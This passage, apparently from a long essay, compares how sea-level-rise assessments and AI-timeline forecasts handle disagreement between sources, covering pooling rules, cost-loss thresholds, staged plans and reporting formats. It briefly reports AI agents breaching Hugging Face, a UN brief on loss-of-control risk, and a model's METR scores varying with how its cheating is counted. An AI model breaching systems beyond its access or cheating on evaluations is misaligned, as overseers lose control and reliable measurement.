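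Ice-sheet modellers faced the same choice over whether to include collapsing cliffs. Leaving the process out gave a thin tail, and including it with guessed numbers gave a fat one, but neither tail came from data. The physicist was right that the documentation made the guesses look better supported than they were, but the forecasters were right that using a straight line also means guessing that the process has no effect. The sensible response is to publish the forecast both with and without the process. These results were available for the *AI 2027* model, whose median inputs gave January 2027 with accelerating horizons and September 2028 without them, a gap of 20 months.

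By December 2025, the critique and the rebuilding that followed had moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs, about five years later. According to the AI Futures Project, about two of those years came from correcting the old model's overestimate of AI's effect on research before the superhuman coder, which was due partly to a bug and partly to ignoring diminishing returns. Slower growth in chips and staff, a limit on computation for experiments, and revised inputs added about a year each. These corrections to the model changed the forecasters' views more than the new evidence about AI had.

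Then, in November 2026, the METR estimate moved all of them back towards 2027, this time for the even harder milestone of a superhuman AI researcher. If the new dates prove right, the flawed model will have been closer than its careful replacement. A faulty calculation can produce an accurate date, so one accurate forecast would not show that the 10% parameter was right, but it would suggest that the corrections removed too much feedback.

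### When an adjustment adds information

During the dispute, one reader objected that if the forecasters tune the inputs until the output feels right, the model only illustrates their intuition. Lifland answered that he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent, and agreed that the number of free inputs was a reason to distrust the model. Experienced forecasters' intuition has some value, but an assessor who averages the output of a model tuned this way with the same people's survey answers would be counting that intuition twice.

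One check is whether the final forecast changes when the model does. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 after the mid-2025 corrections, and then to 2035 as the new model took shape. Kokotajlo also moved his dates later because of the modelling, against his own intuition. If someone's adjusted date stayed the same when the model's output changed by five years, the model would not be influencing their forecast.

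An adjustment is also more credible when it responds to something specific that the model omits. Lifland, on data, and Halstead, on chip production, each identify a process and the direction of its effect. Their adjustments go opposite ways at different stages, later for the automated coder and faster after it, which is hard to explain as a preference for late or early dates. An adjustment for "unknown unknowns" identifies no process, so its direction needs another justification. Lifland relied on experience, since his 2030 median for the superhuman coder had looked better to him than the old model's December 2028.

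That was one comparison, made before either date had arrived, and the METR estimate has since weakened it. Forecasters could build a better record by publishing the raw output beside every adjusted forecast, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead already do, and scoring both on quantities that resolve within months. If an automated coder arrives before late 2030, Lifland's December 2025 adjustment will have made the forecast worse, and forecasters can use the size of the miss to decide how much to add for unknown errors next time.

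## What should be reported, and decided, if the disagreement remains?

Sources may still disagree about the tail after an assessor has matched the definitions, tested the forecasters and compared pooling rules. The assessor then has to choose what to report, and someone else has to act on it.

### One curve or several

Merging projections into a single curve hides how much they disagree. The merged projection by Grandey and colleagues gives a 16% chance of more than a metre of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions, but the four projections behind it range from 2% to 51%. Someone who sees only the 16% can't tell how much it depends on the merging rule. Merging also fixes how much weight the worst credible projection gets, which is only partly a scientific question. The right weight depends on what the reader stands to lose, and a cautious reader may reasonably want a higher one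 than the assessor chose. Kopp and colleagues point out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs one well-defined distribution. A merged curve provides one, but the result of the analysis may then depend on the merging rule.

The case for reporting one curve is that readers may plan poorly or misread the projections without it. In 2021 the IPCC gave no 5th to 95th percentile range for sea level, and Grandey and colleagues argue that this undermined planning where people can tolerate little risk. They also warn that readers may mistake the outer edge of a p-box for a probability distribution. That edge jumps from the lowest projection to the highest at the median, so treating it as a forecast assigns no probability to the heights in between, which are among the most likely.

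Readers who get no number may also supply their own. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) quotes a 2025 speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She said that at the time of the last EU budget people had not expected AI to approach human reasoning until around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She gave a single date with no probability, which is much narrower than anything the forecasters had published.

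These arguments are compatible. Grandey and colleagues themselves advise assessment panels to publish the p-box or the separate projections beside the merged curve. If only one fits, the separate projections are easier to defend, because readers can merge them on their own but can't recover them from the merged curve.

### How readers used the IPCC's range

The IPCC's Fifth Report of 2013 gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise, and the chapter's writers meant that the true value had about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on those numbers and had no IPCC author among their writers. None used the intended meaning. Four read the range as having a 90% probability, and the fifth used the IPCC's general definition of "likely", which is anything from 66% to 100%.

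Mistaking a two-thirds range for a 90% range matters most in the tail. A two-thirds range leaves about a 17% chance of a value above its top, while a 90% range leaves about 5%. A planner who would act on a 10% chance would therefore wrongly do nothing.

The error was easy to make because the panel explained why it had downgraded the models' 90% range in a footnote to the summary table. The caveat about collapsing Antarctic ice had only slightly more effect. Four of the five assessments considered extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason for doing so.

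Five assessments are a small sample, and several of the reviewers helped design the later IPCC format they recommend. Nobody seems to have compared the formats in a proper trial. According to the preprint of the same review, *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), research evaluating these formats is limited and unsystematic.

### Formats tried since

In 2019 the IPCC removed one source of confusion by defining "likely range" as exactly the 17th to 83rd percentiles. Kopp and colleagues compare several ways that American states and cities had meanwhile tried to show the upper tail.

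California's 2017 sea-level assessment gave percentiles up to the 99.5th and added a high-end scenario called H++, with no probability. The state's planning guidance reproduced the table and recommended the 83rd percentile for projects with low risk aversion and H++ for those with extremely high risk aversion. H++ reached planners because it was a column in the main table. But without a probability, planners can't weigh the scenario against the cost of preparing for it, so H++ is mainly useful for checking whether a plan would still work if the scenario happened.

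New Jersey's 2019 panel on sea-level rise reported bounds on probabilities, with a ">83% chance" of exceeding the lower end of its likely range and a "<17% chance" of exceeding the upper end. In practice, the upper figure came from the ice-sheet experts and the lower one from more conventional projections. Reporting bounds avoids false precision, but "<17%" could mean 16% or 1%. That is enough to rule out a precaution that makes sense only at a probability above 17%, but not to show that any precaution is worth taking.

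Maryland and the IPCC made opposite choices about where to put low-confidence projections. Maryland put both sets of projections in tables in an early draft, then moved the ice-cliff results into the text out of concern that readers would miss the difference in confidence. The IPCC's Sixth Report kept its low-confidence projections in the main tables. Since only one of the five regional assessments cited the earlier caveat in words, the IPCC's choice looks better, provided the curve is clearly labeled.

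The Sixth Report also gave the dates at which the sea would pass heights from 0.5 to 2 metres. These dates are useful to an engineer whose sea wall fails at a known height. They also show that, for the lower heights, the uncertainty is mainly about when the sea will pass them.

### When the disagreement changes a decision

Suppose a port can pay a cost C now to prevent a loss L that it would suffer if the sea rose by more than a metre by 2100. If the probability of that rise is p, the expected loss without the precaution is p × L. The precaution is worth taking if p × L is greater than C, which is the same as

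p > C / L.

Let the loss be 100 units. The table shows what the port should do at different costs if it believes the lowest projection, the merged figure or the highest projection.

| Cost of the precaution | At 2% | At 16% | At 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take it | take it | take it |
| 10 | don't | take it | take it |
| 30 | don't | don't | take it |
| 60 | don't | don't | don't |

If C/L is below 0.02 or above 0.51, the port can decide whether to take the precaution without choosing which source to believe. The weights matter only between those values, where the merged probability of 0.16 justifies the precaution if C/L is below 0.16. An assessor who knows the costs in advance can therefore check, before debating the weights, whether they could change the decision. If the precaution prevents only half of the loss, the probability needed to justify it doubles to 2C/L.

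The figures also assume very high emissions. Under low emissions, the four projections give between 0% and 7%, and the merged figure is 4%. If the port gives very high emissions a one-in-ten chance and treats every other case as low emissions, the range becomes 0.2% to 11.4% and the merged figure is 5.2%. A precaution costing 10 no longer looks worthwhile at that merged figure. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because current policies point to emissions between the two scenarios. The IPCC had too little research to produce low-confidence projections for that middle range.

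#### Putting a fixed weight on the worse bound

A decision-maker who dislikes ambiguity can lean towards the worse projection by a stated amount. Let High(q) and Low(q) be the highest and lowest values that any source gives at percentile q. The "effective distribution", which Grandey and colleagues take from earlier work on decisions under uncertainty, is

E(q) = a × High(q) + (1 − a) × Low(q).

The number a, between 0 and 1, measures the decision-maker's aversion to ambiguity. At 0 the decision-maker uses the mildest value at every percentile, and at 1 the most severe.

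In the pooling example, the model's bell curve gives a 2.3% chance of more than a metre and the experts' curve gives 50%, which is close to the real range.

| | More than 1.0 m | More than 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2.3% | almost 0 |
| a = 0.25 | 17% | 0.1% |
| a = 0.5 | 32% | 2.3% |
| a = 0.75 | 43% | 8.2% |
| a = 1 | 50% | 15.9% |
| Linear pool with equal weights, for comparison | 26% | 7.9% |

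Even a neutral-sounding value of *a*, such as 0.5, is a subjective choice, as Grandey and colleagues acknowledge. With only two sources, setting *a* to 0.5 is the same as averaging their percentiles. The result is more cautious than the linear pool about a rise of 1 m but much less cautious about 1.5 m, where *a* has to be about 0.74 to match the linear pool. Anyone choosing *a* should therefore check the result at the height that would cause the damage.

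The advantage of a is that the person who bears the loss can choose it openly. In this example, a 16% chance of more than a metre corresponds to an a of about 0.23, so a port that adopts a merged figure of about 16% is leaning towards the models, whether or not it intends to.

### Staged plans and triggers

A port can leave some decisions for later. Kopp and colleagues describe "adaptation pathways", which start with steps that people are unlikely to regret and set out what to do as particular thresholds approach.

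Suppose a full barrier costs 30 units. The port can instead spend 3 now on foundations that could carry a barrier, and pay the 30 only if monitoring shows rapid ice loss. Suppose the warning comes in time in 90% of the cases where the sea would pass a metre, and false alarms occur in 5% of the others. If the chance of passing a metre is 16%, the chance of a warning is 0.9 × 16% + 0.05 × 84% = 18.6%, and the chance of a loss without warning is 1.6%. The expected cost is 3 + 30 × 0.186 + 100 × 0.016, or about 10. The table gives the expected costs for all three probabilities.

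| | At 2% | At 16% | At 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 16 | 51 |
| Build the barrier now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Staged plan, warning in time in 90% of cases | 5 | 10 | 23 |
| Staged plan, warning in time in 50% of cases | 6 | 15 | 37 |

With a good warning, the staged plan is the cheapest option at both 16% and 51%, and at 2% it costs only 3 units more than doing nothing, so the port can adopt it without knowing which source is right. But at 51%, building at once is cheaper if the warning comes in time in fewer than about 70% of cases. Staging therefore requires the port to estimate the warning's lead time instead of the tail probability, and lead time is often easier to estimate for sea level than for AI.

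### How official assessments report AI timelines

None of the main official assessments of 2026 gives a probability distribution for the arrival of advanced AI. They mostly use scenarios.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) had more than a hundred contributors and was mandated by the governments that attended the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley. It presents four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The report describes all four as plausible and finds little agreement among experts about which is most likely. It gives numbers for one disagreement, between experts and superforecasters in the pilot study of a threefold acceleration.

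The UK Government Office for Science uses a similar form in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which has five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", grouped by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. An earlier edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, reminds readers that scenarios "are not predictions".

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a 40-member body created by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report with short-, medium- and long-term trajectories. It puts self-improving AI agents in the long term but gives no dates or probabilities, so readers can't tell how far this is from the extrapolations that put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two are far apart if "long term" means a decade or more.

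Like California's H++, scenarios are useful because a ministry can test a plan against each one. But "plausible" covers everything from 2% to 51%, and a list of scenarios without probabilities doesn't change when evidence arrives. In the OECD's stalled scenario, gains run into fundamental limits after 2025. Rapid progress during 2026 makes a stall before 2030 less likely, though still possible, so a published probability would have had to fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* extrapolated that by 2027 AI might handle software tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate. METR measured just over three hours in May 2026, three months after the report came out.

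The UN panel has shown that an official body can publish numbers elicited from experts. On productivity, it sets cautious and optimistic economic forecasts beside the median from a large survey of experts, 1.2% a year by 2030 and 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. But the main text describes the 1.2% as AI's contribution, according to a mixed group of experts, while the footnote describes it as the economists' median for total productivity growth, which would include growth unrelated to AI. A reader could easily take away the wrong quantity, as with the IPCC's footnote in 2013.

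The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has better wording on extreme risk. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its September brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The IPCC's first three reports made that mistake when they described a poorly understood collapse as unlikely.

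Negele and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, think AGI could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, with a non-trivial chance of an earlier date. They decline to give a narrow interval. They report Epoch AI's averages for models and for judgments side by side and note that the figures date from 2023. But they quote only the earlier of the researcher survey's two dates, a 50% chance by the 2040s, and omit the median of 2116 from its question about occupations. Their policy report therefore leaves out part of the disagreement in the survey.

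### Which AI decisions depend on the early tail

Negele and colleagues use near-term AGI as a planning scenario and recommend that the European Commission order a report on how to prepare. Such a report costs so little compared with the possible loss that even a very small probability would justify it. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to start work immediately on the most challenging scenarios because timelines may be short and the stakes are large. This argument applies the cost-loss rule without numbers, so it is a good argument for cheap preparations but a weaker one for expensive measures, which need an actual probability to justify them.

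The disagreement matters less for precautions that would help whenever AGI arrived before 2039. The expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by then, and the November 2026 extrapolations give 35–65% by the end of 2027. On either view, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent. The panel's milestone is stricter, but a looser one would only raise its 20%, so the conclusion still holds.

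The disagreement matters for precautions that are useful only if AI arrives very soon, such as halting a large training programme next year or moving a regulator's whole staff onto emergency planning. The simplest outside view gives about a 0.5% chance of arrival in the next two years. Whether to take a precaution with a C/L between 0.005 and about 0.35 therefore depends on whom the government believes. Lead time also matters, because a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A country that wants its own chips before 2030 has to decide now, since a trigger in 2028 would come too late.

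Clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, a problem the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the "evidence dilemma." In the port example, this means the warning may come in time in fewer than 70% of cases. The panel's next annual report will inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Lifland and colleagues' filtered model puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in February 2027, so annual reports could come too late to warn of it. The panel also issues shorter briefs, and the one on the Hugging Face breach came out about two months after the incident.

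#### Choosing triggers for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends monitoring how well AI does on real-world tasks, how fast algorithms improve, and whether new kinds of abilities appear. To trigger a decision, an indicator also needs a threshold, a measurement rule and an action agreed beforehand.

The most useful triggers are events that would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. In the pilot study, superforecasters raised their probability of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20%, when they supposed that AI had beaten human researchers on month-long projects. The two groups would disagree today about a precaution against that acceleration with a C/L of 0.15, but both would support it after that result. A government could pass a law now that would impose the precaution only if that result occurs, without having to change the sceptics'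 current forecasts.

The rule for measuring a trigger deserves as much care as its threshold. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, so a 40-hour trigger would have fired under some counting rules and not others. How much AI speeds up AI research is closer to the process in dispute, but a trigger set at a 1.5-fold speed-up would have fired on Lifland and colleagues' figure for Anthropic (1.7) and not on Tadepalli's (1.4). Where two credible methods disagree, the law should state which one counts, or let either trigger a less burdensome response and require both for a more burdensome one.

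Rules that depend on training computation also need regular revision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that by 2030 developers might reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computation. A fixed limit on computation would then no longer cover many of the systems it was meant to cover.

### A reporting format for AI

An assessment could give each source its own column and put every qualification in the table, because readers of the IPCC's reports often missed the text around the tables. Two forecasts from 2026 show what this would look like.

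| | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Lifland's adjusted forecast, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Most panellists would agree that a commercial AI outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work | The leading AI company would give up its human software engineers before its AI |
| Condition | None, so slowdowns count | Nobody deliberately slows development |
| 5th percentile | Not published; about 20% by 2039 | Not published; 10% by June 2027 |
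| 50th percentile | Between 2050 and 2065 | January 2030 |
| 95th percentile | After 2100 or never | Not published; 90% by October 2070 |
| Leaves out | Evidence since May 2026; any reasoning that a reader could rerun | Delays in commercial use; a shortage of training data, except through a judged delay |
| Pooled figure | None, because the events differ | None, because the events differ |

Neither source published a 5th percentile, although a cautious government most needs the early tail. Survey organisers and modellers could supply it with almost no extra work. A third column should hold an outside view, because its tiny probability of early arrival sets the lower end of the range.

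Where the events match, the report should give the pooled figure with its rule and weights, and the result of at least one other rule. For the tournament's superforecasters, the entry would read: "Transformative AI by 2070: 28% (linear pool, equal weights on the direct answer of 3.75% and the 53% implied by the group's own inputs; the geometric pool gives 17%)." This format is clumsy, but it ensures that anyone who copies the entry also copies the disagreement.

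The table should also give each source's probability of arrival by a few fixed dates, such as the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. AI forecasters usually publish dates, but the cost-loss rule needs a probability by a deadline. Sea-level assessors made the opposite change, adding dates to a format based on heights because engineers needed them.
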